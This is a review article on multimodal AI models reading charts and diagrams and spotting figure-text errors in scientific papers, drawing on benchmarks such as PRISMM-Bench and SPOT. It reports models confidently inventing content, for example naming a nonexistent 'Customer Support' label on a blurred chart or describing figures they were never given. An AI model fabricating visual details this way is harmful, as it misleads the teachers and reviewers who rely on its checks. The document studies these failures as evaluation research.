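Without these tools, the models were poor at telling when they had misread something. Lau and colleagues asked them to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Even among answers rated 4 or 5, no model was right more than about 30% of the time. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave those ratings to more than 96% of its answers, so users could not have relied on them to decide which answers to check.

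### The same data as a table and as a chart

Ho, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Format Matters*, kept the reasoning the same and changed only the format of the evidence. They took 70 tables of results from computer science papers and 162 claims about them, then plotted the same numbers as charts. A model received a claim with the table as text, with a chart, or with both, and had to decide whether the evidence supported or refuted the claim.

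They scored the models by macro-F1, which combines precision and detection rate for each of the two labels and averages the results. Scores run from 0 to 100, and random guessing would get about 50. They also tested the models on a second set of 152 claims, which researchers had written while looking at existing charts and the data behind them. The four models that read charts best in the first set scored as follows.

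| Model | First set, table | First set, chart | First set, both | Second set, table | Second set, chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 86.3 | 68.5 | 88.0 | 92.1 | 90.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 86.2 | 67.6 | 86.2 | 93.0 | 86.7 |
| InternVL3-38B | 82.4 | 62.5 | 88.8 | 90.1 | 86.2 |
| InternVL3-14B | 81.1 | 62.4 | 84.9 | 89.8 | 82.2 |

In the first set, these models scored 18 to 20 points lower with a chart than with a table. Eleven of the twelve models did better with the table, and the twelfth scored just under 58 with either. The claims and numbers were identical in both formats, so most of the loss must come from reading the chart.

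The gap was only 2 to 8 points in the second set. One likely reason is that people had designed those charts to be read and had written the claims while looking at them. In the first set, a program drew the charts from tables that their authors had not plotted. People could still read these charts. On a sample of 50 claims from the first set, two master's students scored 94.0 with tables and 96.0 with charts, a difference of about one claim.

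The type of chart mattered much less than the switch from table to chart. Across all twelve models, the average score was 53.0 for plain bar charts, 51.9 for line charts, 51.3 for charts with the methods and metrics swapped, and 50.4 for bars that differed by pattern instead of colour. These averages include some models that could hardly do the task. LLaVA-v1.6-34B scored 33.3 on the charts in the second set, which is what a model would get by giving the same answer to every claim. The four models in the table above scored nearly 4 points lower on patterned bars than on plain ones.

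All twelve were open models, which anyone can download and run, and newer ones have since replaced them, so the gap has probably narrowed. As a precaution, a teacher could still ask students to include the data behind each graph, since these four models did at least as well with both the chart and the table as with the table alone.

### Replacing the picture with a correct description

Another way to separate the two kinds of error is to describe the image in words, so that the model doesn't have to read it. *Lost in Perception* (Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on physics and geometry problems with diagrams. It compared their performance when given the question alone, the question with the diagram, and the question with a description of the diagram, either the model's own or a correct one written by a person. If a model fails with the diagram but succeeds with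 the correct description, it presumably could do the reasoning but misread the diagram.

How much the human description helped depended heavily on how hard the problems were. On Geometry3K, which contains school geometry problems, average accuracy rose from 46.9% with the diagram to 73.2% with the human description. On competition problems from OlympiadBench, it rose only from 32.1% to 32.4%. Accuracy on the three physics sets rose by between 2 and 10 points. So misreading diagrams held the models back on school geometry, but they mostly failed the olympiad problems for other reasons.

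Jaiswal and colleagues put more weight on the recovery rate, the share of failed problems that a model solved once it had the correct description. In physics, this ranged from 7% for LLaMA-4 Maverick to 61% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and in geometry from 33% to 58%. These figures probably overstate the role of perception because they include the problems a model newly solved but not the ones it newly failed. Gemini 2.5 Flash recovered 54% of its failures in geometry, which by itself would have added about 19 points to its accuracy. Its accuracy rose by only 2 points, from 65.0% to 67.0%, so it must have failed many problems that it had solved with the diagram. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since a model can give different answers to the same question.

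Jaiswal and colleagues' definition of perception also makes a high recovery rate more likely, because it includes recognising the principles that a diagram depicts and leaves only the derivation to reasoning. Their correct descriptions appear to cover those principles as well as the objects and values. A description which states that momentum is conserved in a collision gives the model part of the solution.

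Diagrams sometimes seemed to make models less accurate. Of the problems that a model solved from the text alone, it got between 5.6% and 46.1% wrong when it also received the diagram, depending on the model and the problem set. Some of this was presumably chance. The published tables are inconsistent about whether diagrams helped Gemini 2.5 Flash in physics. One gives 33.2% without the diagram and 44.0% with it, and another reverses the two numbers. None of the five models was at the frontier when the paper appeared, and Jaiswal and colleagues say that others should repeat the test on stronger ones.

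In chemistry, reasoning can be the main difficulty for models even when every question includes an image. In *ChemExplain*, Chen, Baker and colleagues (2026) showed models a molecule or reaction, described an effect chemists had observed, and offered four explanations, each based on a different feature of the structure. The best model chose correctly 78.6% of the time. The researchers classed 71.4% of its errors on 600 of the questions as choosing the wrong feature to explain the effect, rather than misreading the structure or lacking the chemistry knowledge. The answer options already name the relevant features, so the model has less to find in the image. A marker who asks a model whether a graph supports a student's explanation may therefore see different errors from one who asks it for the value at a particular point.

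### Missing labels and false captions

A judge also has to notice when it can't read part of a figure. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) collected 250 bar, line and pie charts from research papers. In 228 of them, they blurred a piece of text that nobody could work out from the rest of the chart, then asked eight models about it without mentioning the blur. GPT-5.2 gave a specific answer 96% of the time and expressed any doubt only 8% of the time. On a chart where the label "Academic Funding" was unreadable, it answered "Customer Support", a category that appeared nowhere in the figure. Gemini 3.1 Pro expressed doubt in 71% of cases, and no other model did so in more than 19%.

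An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this difference, because GPT-5.2 scored 91.6 out of 100 for describing intact charts and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.2. When the chart was blurred, GPT-5.2 mentioned a problem more often when describing the whole chart freely (23% of cases) than when answering direct questions. Direct questions seem to push it towards an answer, which is a concern for marking because a rubric is largely a list of direct questions. The result resembles GPT-5.4's undeclared failures on the Montevideo lab reports.

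Oamen and colleagues also asked questions that contained false assumptions. One referred to a benchmark line that wasn't on the chart, another gave a value as about 20 when the chart showed 14, and a third asked for the statistical significance of differences, which the chart could not establish. On a scale from 0 for accepting the false assumption to 1 for rejecting it, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.91 and GPT-5.2 averaged 0.81. Both models did worse at rejecting invented chart elements than at rejecting unanswerable questions. The prompt had told them to point out anything missing from the figure, so they might well do worse without that warning.

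In a further test, the researchers asked models to describe 100 figures whose captions were mostly accurate but contained two or three false claims. Where the descriptions by GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro touched on a false claim, they followed the image rather than the caption 89% of the time. Phi-4 Multimodal, a much weaker model, did so only 5% of the time. Even the 89% score doesn't show that a model would flag false captions in a review, because it could score well by describing the image correctly without pointing out that the caption was wrong. The score also left out false claims that the description didn't address.

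The study also tested how well a language model, GPT-4o, could grade the descriptions. People checked 120 of them and found invented content in 30, but GPT-4o noticed it in only 2 of those 30. It was better at catching wrong numbers, flagging 47 of the 55 descriptions that people had flagged. GPT-4o is an old model by now, but a marker needs to catch plausible inventions like these in a student's account of a graph.

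### The newest models on easy pictures

The strongest models of late 2026 read simple images much better than the models in these studies. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try. GPT-5.6 Sol, which shared first place in VIALS, reached 87.2%, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 97.8%. Lau and colleagues did not test GPT-6.2 Astra, which might do considerably better than 26.5% on their laboratory images. But GPT-5.6 Sol's results show that a model can be good at reading everyday pictures and still fail on most laboratory ones.

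Models are somewhat less consistent than their single-try scores suggest. Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and calculated how often a model would get all four right on four attempts each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The top five averaged 85.8%, with GPT-6.2 Astra at 92.4% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 80.5%. With a single-try accuracy of about 97%, randomly scattered errors would have produced an average of only about 60%, but the errors were concentrated on particular questions. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six of its runs, so asking the same model again would often repeat the mistake.

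Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudging a position, direction or path made up 31%, and miscounting, often by one, made up another 23%. A language model that could see the images, unlike the one in VIALS, assigned these causes, and a second model put the share for perception at 72%. The 73% depends on the mix of questions. More than half of them included an image, and Kelly and colleagues had chosen questions that earlier models got wrong. Only 7 of the 136 sets were about charts. On everyday scenes, *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributes 53% of failures to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. Most of the rest fall into a separate category for inferring what an image implies.

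Longer reasoning helped models little on visual tasks. When Kelly and colleagues raised the models' reasoning effort from low to the highest setting, the score for 16 correct answers in a row rose by 28.5 points on questions with strict rules to follow, but by only 5.0 points on charts and 1.9 on counting objects. This makes it more likely that the large gains in VIALS came from cropping, enlarging and measuring the images rather than from extra reasoning.

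## Checking figures against the text of a whole paper

In the chart tests, the model was given the image to read. A reviewer of a whole paper has to decide which figures to check and against which sentences, and most of the figures will be fine. When researchers showed the best models of 2025 the conflicting parts of a paper and offered four descriptions of the conflict, the models picked the right one about two times in three. Other researchers asked newer models only to review complete papers containing such conflicts, and about one review in thirty reported the problem.

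### Choosing among four answers

*PRISMM-Bench* (Selch, Hou and colleagues, 2025) collects errors that human reviewers noticed in papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference that publishes its reviews. It uses 18,009 reviews of rejected or withdrawn papers whose authors had not replied, because authors who reply usually fix such errors in the public version. A language model picked out 6,056 possible inconsistencies from the reviews. The first author then checked these against the PDFs and kept only factual conflicts that a reader could recognise without deep specialist knowledge.

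This left 384 inconsistencies in 353 papers. The largest groups were conflicts within a single figure (23.7%) and conflicts between a figure and the text (21.9%). Reviewers had flagged at least one such error in 17.0% of the papers submitted to ICLR in 2025.

The benchmark has three tasks, each with four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. In the first, the model identifies the inconsistency. In the second, it chooses a correction. In the third, it sees one element, such as a figure, and picks the element that conflicts with it. For the first two tasks, the model sees the relevant excerpts, the full pages they come from, or the whole paper. Four of the 21 models scored as follows (in %).

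| Model | Identify, excerpts | Identify, page | Identify, whole paper | Correct, excerpts | Correct, whole paper | Match | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 63.8 | 58.1 | 46.9 | 54.4 | 41.1 | 70.3 | 53.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 54.7 | 39.8 | 61.2 | 36.7 | 66.7 | 52.8 |
| GLM-4.5V | 51.8 | 45.8 | 40.9 | 43.2 | 33.1 | 52.1 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49.7 | 44.0 | 35.4 | 37.2 | 25.3 | 32.8 | 37.1 |

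GPT-5 had the highest average, which also covers corrections on single pages. All four models did worse with the whole paper than with the excerpts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 26 points on identification. Some of this loss may come from small print rather than from the difficulty of searching, because Selch and colleagues placed several pages side by side in each image to fit a whole paper into five images. They tested the effect of image resolution only on excerpts.

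### What the question gives away

The first version of the benchmark was much easier because the wording helped the models. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified 84.4% of the inconsistencies when the questions named the figure and the subject of the conflict, and 79.4% when the question was generic. Without the paper, given only the generic question and the answer options, it still got 57.6% right, apparently by using the length and phrasing of the options. Selch and colleagues then rewrote the answers as short structured records, which lowered the score to 34.0% without the paper and 69.5% with the excerpts.

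The same problem affects the study's comparison of models with people. On questions with the original, full-sentence answers, eight researchers got 77.5% right with excerpts and 65.0% with the whole paper, where the survey told them which parts to look at. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 81.6% and 83.8% on the same wording, but it also got 70.1% without seeing any of the paper, whereas the people got 27.5%. With the structured answers, Gemini's score on whole papers fell to 37.8%, but no people took that version. So the study doesn't establish whether people or models are better at this.

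Even a perfectly worded question reveals that something is wrong, so the model never has to judge whether a figure is sound, and false alarms aren't penalized. One of the four answers also describes the error, so the model can check specific claims instead of searching for an unknown problem, and it can find the right answer by ruling out the others.

One figure in the benchmark shows how reasoning can help. It is a bar chart of the number of successful jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a language model to break its safety rules. Some of the error bars extend below zero, although a count can't be negative. InternVL3.5 38B, a mid-sized open model, had to pick the chart's flaw from four possible answers. With reasoning turned on, it chose the error bars after ruling out the other three answers, because the labels didn't overlap, the axis was long enough and the chart needed no legend. With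 reasoning turned off, it chose overlapping labels, although the labels were legible.

Zhang and colleagues later gave the same paper, along with 30 others, to six models for open-ended review. Their graders judged that none of the 48 reviews diagnosed the problem with the error bars.

Being told that a paper contains an inconsistency probably helps models more than seeing answer options does. Selch and colleagues also asked models to describe the inconsistency in their own words. Three models graded the answers, and 40 to 62% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 scored above 3 out of 5. These figures are rough, because the graders often disagreed and tended to favour models from their own family, but the scores are still far above what models achieve when nobody tells them that there is an inconsistency.

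### Reviewing without a hint

Zhang and colleagues gave six models the pages of each paper as images and asked for a thorough, critical review. The prompt told the models to base their criticisms on the paper and not to assume that the paper contained an error. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano; Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite; and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model was due to review each paper eight times. In half the reviews, a coloured border surrounded either the flawed figure or an unrelated one. The borders made no clear difference to the diagnoses, so the results below combine all 1,445 completed reviews.

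In the paper with the misplaced photograph, only the diagram and its caption reveal the conflict, so a reviewer has to compare one small part of the drawing with one clause of the caption. A review that praised the diagram as a clear overview would count as mentioning it, and one that called it cluttered would count as raising a concern. To diagnose the error, a review would have to point out that the diagram shows a photograph going into a set-up meant for text.

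Across all the papers, 39.4% of reviews did not mention the flawed figure or table, and 34.2% mentioned it without criticism. Another 23.2% raised a concern that the graders did not accept as the documented error. The remaining 3.3%, or 47 reviews, gave a diagnosis that the graders accepted.

A review's mention of a figure is very weak evidence that the model checked it. The reviews mentioned the flawed element 57.9% of the time and the nearest unflawed one 53.6% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. In a later run, some models received only the extracted text, with a placeholder for each figure. They mentioned the flawed figure about as often (43.0%) as models that saw the pages (40.9%). An author therefore can't assume from a confident paragraph about Figure 3 that the model compared the figure with anything, or even saw it.

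### Naming the figure

In the later run, Zhang and colleagues changed the request to see what would help. Every condition used the same 31 papers and six models, for 186 reviews in total.

| Added to the request | Accepted diagnoses | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.3% | 1.1–8.1% |
| An instruction to check all figures and tables for contradictions | 7.0% | 2.7–12.4% |
| The name of the flawed figure | 20.4% | 13.4–28.5% |
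| The name of the figure and a question about its consistency | 17.2% | 10.2–25.3% |
| The model's own shortlist of three figures, with the same question | 4.8% | 1.6–8.6% |

When the prompt named the figure, without saying that anything was wrong with it, the number of accepted diagnoses rose from 8 to 38. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 16.1% to 45.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro from 9.7% to 35.5%, and GPT-5.4 from 0% to 19.4%; only GPT-5 nano stayed at 0%.

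This suggests that choosing what to check is a large part of the difficulty. But naming one figure also hints that something may be wrong with it. When the figure was named, the share of reviews that raised a concern about it rose from 19.9% to 82.3%, under a loose definition that counted any sentence naming the figure and containing a word such as "not" or "unclear". No condition named a sound figure, so we don't know how many of these concerns the models would have raised even if the figure had been sound.

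The checking instruction had no clear effect by itself. Its estimated benefit was 2.7 percentage points, but the interval runs from a loss of 3.2 to a gain of 9.1, so it might still have doubled the detection rate. When the prompt already named the figure, also asking about consistency led the models to claim more contradictions, but accepted diagnoses of the documented ones fell slightly. Two other models, which did not know the right answers, judged whether each review claimed a contradiction, and the share that did rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. Some of the extra claims could point to other real errors in the papers, but human auditors rarely found such errors in the open-ended reviews they checked.

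For the shortlist, the model first picked the five figures or tables most central to the paper's claims and ranked three of them for checking. It then reviewed the paper again with those three named. This used about twice as many tokens as an ordinary review and achieved almost nothing. The top three included the flawed figure in only 34.4% of runs, which is unsurprising because a mistake can just as easily be in a minor figure as in a central one. Even in the 64 runs where the shortlist included the flawed figure, the models diagnosed the error only 4 times. The same models had diagnosed it 13 times on the same papers when they were given the same question about consistency with only that figure named.

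Zhang and colleagues did not test the alternative of asking about each figure separately. This would guarantee that one of the questions covers the right figure, but it might also produce an objection to nearly every figure, and someone would have to check all the objections.

Models often criticize the wrong element even when they have both sides of the comparison. For 14 of the papers, Zhang and colleagues gave the models a crop of the flawed element next to the clause it contradicted. The models diagnosed 15.5% of these conflicts, compared with 22.6% when the prompt only named the figure. That difference means little with so few papers, but supplying the clause clearly did not solve the problem. Most of the unsuccessful criticisms made with the crop and clause were about something other than the flawed element.

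### Conflicts that only the image shows

In 20 of the 31 papers, only the figure contains the evidence of the error, for example in the route of an arrow or the height of a bar. In the other 11, the evidence is also in the text. The models' accepted diagnoses differed between the two groups.

| Where the evidence is | Extracted text only | Page images | Page images, figure named |
|---|---|---|---|
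| Only in the figure (20 papers) | 0% | 1.7% | 15.8% |
| Also in the text (11 papers) | 6.1% | 9.1% | 28.8% |

For the first group, the percentages correspond to 0, 2 and 19 of 120 reviews. A system that extracts the text and discards the images is therefore useless for these errors, but page images alone added only two diagnoses. A teacher who switches from text extraction to a multimodal model, as the Montevideo results might suggest, can't assume that the model will check the graphs against the write-up, because it may need to be told which graph to look at.

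Zhang and colleagues did not include a test that told the models which figure to examine but gave them only the text. The models could therefore in principle have guessed some of the 19 diagnoses from the caption, although it is hard to guess where an arrow goes.

### How far to trust the 3.3%

The true diagnosis rate may be even lower, since the two human auditors confirmed only 10 of the 19 accepted diagnoses they checked and none of the rejected ones. If the same proportion of all 47 accepted diagnoses were correct, the rate would be about 1.7%. The audit was small, so the correct share could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 75%. Nobody audited the later run, so its comparisons hold only if the graders were about equally lenient in every condition. They may not have been, since a review that discusses the right figure at length may be easier to accept by mistake.

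The true rate could also be higher, because Zhang and colleagues counted as failures the 175 reviews that the graders could not settle. Counting them all as successes would raise the rate to 15.4%, but that is very unlikely to be right, because a second pair of graders rejected most of the ones it assessed.

The models also differed widely, so a different mix would have produced a different average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly diagnosed the error in 15.3% of its reviews, accounting for 37 of the 47 accepted diagnoses. The other five models together did so in 0.8% of theirs. GPT-5.4 mentioned the flawed element in 75.5% of its reviews but diagnosed the error in only 0.8%.

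Some of the targets are debatable. Ten of the 47 diagnoses, including one from each of Sonnet's eight reviews, concern a paper in which a table and a figure rank several options differently. The table counts how often a search procedure selected each option, while the figure shows how well the resulting systems performed after training, so the rankings need not agree. Without this paper, the rate is 2.6%. In 18 of the 31 papers, the figure conflicts with what a knowledgeable reader would expect, as with the error bars below zero, rather than with a statement in the paper. Only the other 13 contain strict contradictions between figure and text. The models did somewhat better on those 13, at 4.9% compared with 2.0%, but the difference could be due to chance.

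We also can't tell from this set whether people would do better than the models. Every target is an error that at least one human reviewer caught, so errors that all the reviewers missed are excluded. ICLR papers usually have several reviewers, and some of the others may well have overlooked the same error, but Zhang and colleagues do not count how many did. A fair comparison would need new human reviews of the same papers, or planted errors that neither the people nor the models knew about.

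Stronger models were available at the time, but Zhang and colleagues used them (Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5) only to grade or check the reviews, not to write them. They also ran the three GPT reviewers at low reasoning effort. This could have hurt the reviewers' performance, since Selch and colleagues found that turning off reasoning reduced InternVL3.5 38B's score on excerpts from 54.4% to 40.4%. Cropping and enlarging figures helped a lot with laboratory images and might help here too, but only after the model has selected a figure to examine.

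### Planted errors in conference papers

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, instead planted 145 errors in 55 of 165 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large then reviewed the papers under various conditions, producing 9,900 reviews. The papers were submitted after both models' training data ended.

The models detected 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review and 22.2% when given a checking prompt. The checking prompt told them to compare the numbers in the abstract with the results and tables, compare claims about figures with the images, and confirm that each reference to a figure or table matched its content. The improvement is clearer than in Zhang and colleagues' study, perhaps because many of the planted errors contradicted something elsewhere in the text, so a model could find them by comparing sentences.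 Detailed instructions similarly improved detection of the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted. Alharbi did not try the checking prompt on clean papers, so it is unclear how many false positives came with the extra detections.

Detection rates depended heavily on the type of error. These are the rates for three types with the ordinary prompt, first with text only and then with figures added.

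| Type of error | Example | Pixtral-Large | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid statistical claim | Adding "(p = 0.08)" to a claim of significant improvement | 67%, 71% | 28%, 17% |
| Contradictory number | Changing a 2.25× speed-up to 2.5× in one place | 36%, 20% | 1%, 3% |
| Reversed trend | Changing "accuracy improves with depth" to "accuracy degrades with depth" | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

A model can tell from a single sentence that a result with *p* = 0.08 does not meet the usual threshold for statistical significance, *p* < 0.05. Finding the wrong speed-up requires comparing two distant passages. Finding the reversed trend may also require reading down a column of a table and working out whether the numbers rise or fall.

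The difference between the two models is less certain than the difference between the types of error, because Pixtral-Large proposed the errors, reviewed the papers and judged whether each review, including its own, had found them. A human check of 63 of its judgements found 92.1% agreement, so the judging was probably adequate. But a model may more easily notice the kinds of error that it would invent.

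The models generally found fewer errors when they were given the figures. With the ordinary prompt, the detection rate fell from 18% to 14% for Pixtral-Large and from 11% to 6% for Qwen2.5-VL. With the checking prompt, Qwen's rate fell from 22% to 16%, while Pixtral's stayed at 25%. The images may have given the models more to process while containing evidence of few of the errors. Alharbi certified only nine errors as purely visual, meaning that the figure alone contradicted the altered sentence. The models did not reliably catch any of them, but nine errors are too few to estimate a rate.

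Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Search, But Scan*, found a similar pattern when models searched whole papers for errors. On a 100-point scale, nine multimodal models scored an average of 4.8 points higher with extracted text than with page images. The score rewards finding the error, citing the evidence and explaining it. Many of the errors in the test papers were also made by editing sentences, which favours text.

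Their results also show that Alharbi's rates are a poor guide to current models. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 0.1 with images and 0.2 with text, while GPT-5 scored 19.2 and 22.5. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and Pixtral-Large dates from November 2024. Despite these low scores, Qwen2.5-VL-72B had been the best chart reader in the tests by Ho and colleagues, which gave it both the claim and the chart. Evidently, a model that is good at checking a claim about a chart can still be almost unable to find the claim to check.

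### Comments on figures the models never saw

According to Alharbi's abstract, half of the text-only reviews described figures that the models had not received. The results section gives no count to support this and does not define what qualifies as a description, even though a model can legitimately say what a figure shows from its caption. The review form also had a field for criticising figures and tables. Models without figures were supposed to write "not assessable" there, but an empty field may still have encouraged them to write something else.

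Other tests suggest that the rate depends heavily on what the model is asked. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) also gave AI reviewers only the text of papers, and it describes comments on unseen figures as "rare in aggregate". In one of its examples, a reviewing model called DeepReview 14B complained that Figure 8 lacked clear axis labels, although it could not see the figure. But when Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked direct questions about images without supplying them, models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. A rubric that asks whether the axes have labels is closer to these direct questions, so the model may well answer even if the software has dropped the graph.

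### Scores that are too high

Alharbi's two models also gave nearly every paper a good score. Human reviewers gave the clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 out of 10, the borderline ones 5.4 and the clearly accepted ones 6.8. With only the text, the models' averages were between 7.0 and 7.2 for all the groups. When the figures were added, the models found fewer errors and gave higher scores, by 0.5 to 0.9 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.1 to 0.2 for Pixtral-Large.

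Revisions can't explain the gap for rejected papers, because the models read the same version as the human reviewers and still scored it more than 3.5 points higher. The public version of an accepted paper is usually the final one, which the authors may have improved after the human reviews.

Alharbi also had Qwen2.5-VL act as an editor, reading the reviews and the paper before deciding whether to accept it. Its decisions matched the conference's 60.6% of the time, as often as a rule that accepted every paper with an average model score of at least 6. The authors' apparent affiliations made no difference to the scores or the errors found.

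Some newer models score papers much less generously. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) compared scores for another set of ICLR papers. Human reviewers gave these papers an average of 4.3, GPT-5 gave them 6.8, and models from the Llama and Qwen families gave them 7.9. Human reviewers scored accepted papers 1.53 points higher than rejected ones. GPT-5 scored them 0.87 points higher, and the Llama and Qwen models scored the two groups almost the same.

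Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, had newer models score 300 ICLR papers. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each gave rejected papers a median score of 4 and accepted papers a median of 6, the same as the human reviewers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's medians were two points higher in each group. In Zhang and colleagues' open-ended reviews, however, GPT-5.4 diagnosed fewer than 1% of the flawed figures, so a sensible overall score does not show that a model has checked the figures.

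## Finding confirmed errors in published papers

Errors that a paper's own authors have admitted are more certain than Zhang and colleagues' figure-text contradictions, some of which were debatable. In May 2025, the best model in a test on such admitted errors found about a fifth of them, and only one in 16 of the errors it reported matched a known one. In June 2026, a Google system found 26 of 29, but all 29 were in equations or proofs, and Google did not publish how many errors the system reported falsely.

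### How SPOT was built

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, assembled SPOT, a set of 83 papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. They started from a dataset of 14,000 withdrawn preprints, with their authors' explanations for withdrawing them, and from PubPeer, a website where readers point out problems in published papers, often anonymously.

GPT-4o first kept only the comments that pointed to a specific section, figure, equation or table, which left 1,855 withdrawn preprints and 25,378 PubPeer entries. It then removed errors that nobody could detect from the paper alone, such as an image copied from a different paper. The team also dropped nearly all papers from before 2024 because the models might have seen them in training, leaving 58 preprints and 215 PubPeer entries. They kept an error only if the authors had explicitly admitted it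 and human annotators could see it in the PDF. The authors responded to 59 of these errors with a correction and to 32 with a retraction.

The mix of errors is partly the team's choice, because they removed many duplicated figures that would otherwise have dominated the set. A different mix would have given every model a different overall score.

The models received each paper as text with its images, on average about 12,900 tokens and 17.5 images. In a pilot, extraction software garbled equations, and the models reported the garbled versions as mistakes. Son and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 correct the text against screenshots of each page, and people checked that every known error was still visible. The researchers asked the models to list and locate every flaw that undermined the paper's validity, but allowed them to answer that there were none.

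A flag counted as correct only if it gave the location of a known error and GPT-4.1 judged that it described the same error. Every other flag counted as a false positive, even if it pointed to a real mistake that was not on the list of known errors.

### Results from May 2025

These are the scores of five of the ten models, averaged over eight runs.

| Model | Precision | Detection rate | Found in at least one of four attempts |
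|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 6.1% | 21.1% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.1% | 10.1% | 25.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 3.0% | 6.0% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8% | 6.0% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.6% | 0.4% | 1.7% |

All of these models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The differences between types of error are more useful. The next table gives the share of each type that three of the models found with four attempts.

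| Type of error | Number | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation or proof | 37 | 67.5% | 38.4% | 1.5% |
| Duplicated figure | 27 | 0% | 5.5% | 41.1% |
| Mismatched data in text, tables or figures | 18 | 25.7% | 36.5% | 19.2% |
| Statistical reporting | 4 | 88.4% | 57.7% | 0% |
| Wrong or mislabelled material | 3 | 62.7% | 0% | 16.5% |
| Experimental set-up | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

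These numbers come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives slightly different ones: 62.6% for o3 on equations, 44.4% for GPT-4.1 on duplicated figures, and 0% instead of 5.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on duplicated figures. The last three rows contain only nine errors in total, so their percentages mean little.

Son and colleagues also tested how much a paper's length affected detection. For 36 errors outside the equation category, they gave the models only the page that contained the error. Gemini 2.5 Pro's detection rate rose by 13.5 percentage points and o3's by 8.5, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B's hardly changed. The stronger models therefore missed some errors because they had to search a whole paper, but Qwen could not find the errors even on a single page.

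They also removed all the images and tested the models on the 48 errors that a reader could find from the text. GPT-4.1's detection rate rose from 0.5% to 8.4%, and most of the weaker models also improved. But the rate fell from 34.6% to 25.7% for o3 and from 13.7% to 6.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so these two seem to have used the figures to understand the paper. That makes o3's complete failure on duplicated figures more surprising.

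### What repeated attempts cost

Results from Son and colleagues suggest that when o3 caught an equation error, a second run on the same paper caught it again nearly half the time. They say the models rarely found the same error again, which seems too strong for o3. A single run found 33.6% of equation errors on average, and at least one of two runs found 51.6%, so both runs must have found 2 × 33.6 − 51.6 = 15.6%. Someone who ran the check twice and kept only the flags that appeared both times would still lose more than half of the correct ones.

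Keeping every flag has the opposite problem, and SPOT's results can be used to estimate its size for a real model. In one attempt, o3 found 18.4% of the 91 errors, or about 17. (By the paper's definitions, this figure should equal the 21.1% detection rate, and Son and colleagues do not explain the difference.) Its precision was 6.1%, so it must have raised about 275 flags in total, or between three and four per paper.

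Four attempts with o3 would produce about 1,100 flags and find 37.8% of the errors, or about 34. That is twice as many errors as one attempt finds but four times as many flags, so precision falls to about 3%. Someone would have to check roughly 47 more flags for each additional error found. This assumes that o3 raises different false flags each time. If it repeats them, merging the duplicates would shorten the list.

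### Duplicated figures

In SPOT, a duplicated figure is an image that authors have reused or manipulated. The same microscope picture might appear once as treated cells and once as untreated cells. This can happen because the authors pasted in the wrong file or because they faked a result. The text around the figure can be consistent, so a reader has to notice that two images are the same.

o3 found none of the 27 duplicates in any of its eight runs, whereas GPT-4.1, which was almost useless on equations, found more than two in five with four attempts. Son and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are weak at analysing figures. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet found 33.3% of the duplicates with reasoning turned on, which doesn't fit that explanation very well. The models may simply have differed in what they thought worth checking.

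Son and colleagues do not break down the false positives by type, so GPT-4.1 may also have reported duplicated images in many papers that had none. Such a false report is more serious than a false complaint about an equation, because it can amount to an accusation of fraud.

The project page for *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* lists only the original results, and no later score on the full benchmark appears to be public, so we don't know how the models of late 2026 would do on the 27 duplicates. They would probably do better if they could run code, since software can compare two images directly, and cropping and measuring helped models a great deal with laboratory images.

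### Mistakes like a student's

Son and colleagues asked specialists to examine o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's reports on a few of the papers. One was a mathematics paper by Dan Petersen and Orsola Tommasi about configuration spaces, which describe the possible arrangements of distinct points in a geometric object. The authors had withdrawn it because of a gap in the arguments for two central theorems. Both models criticised only Section 3, the one part that the gap did not affect.

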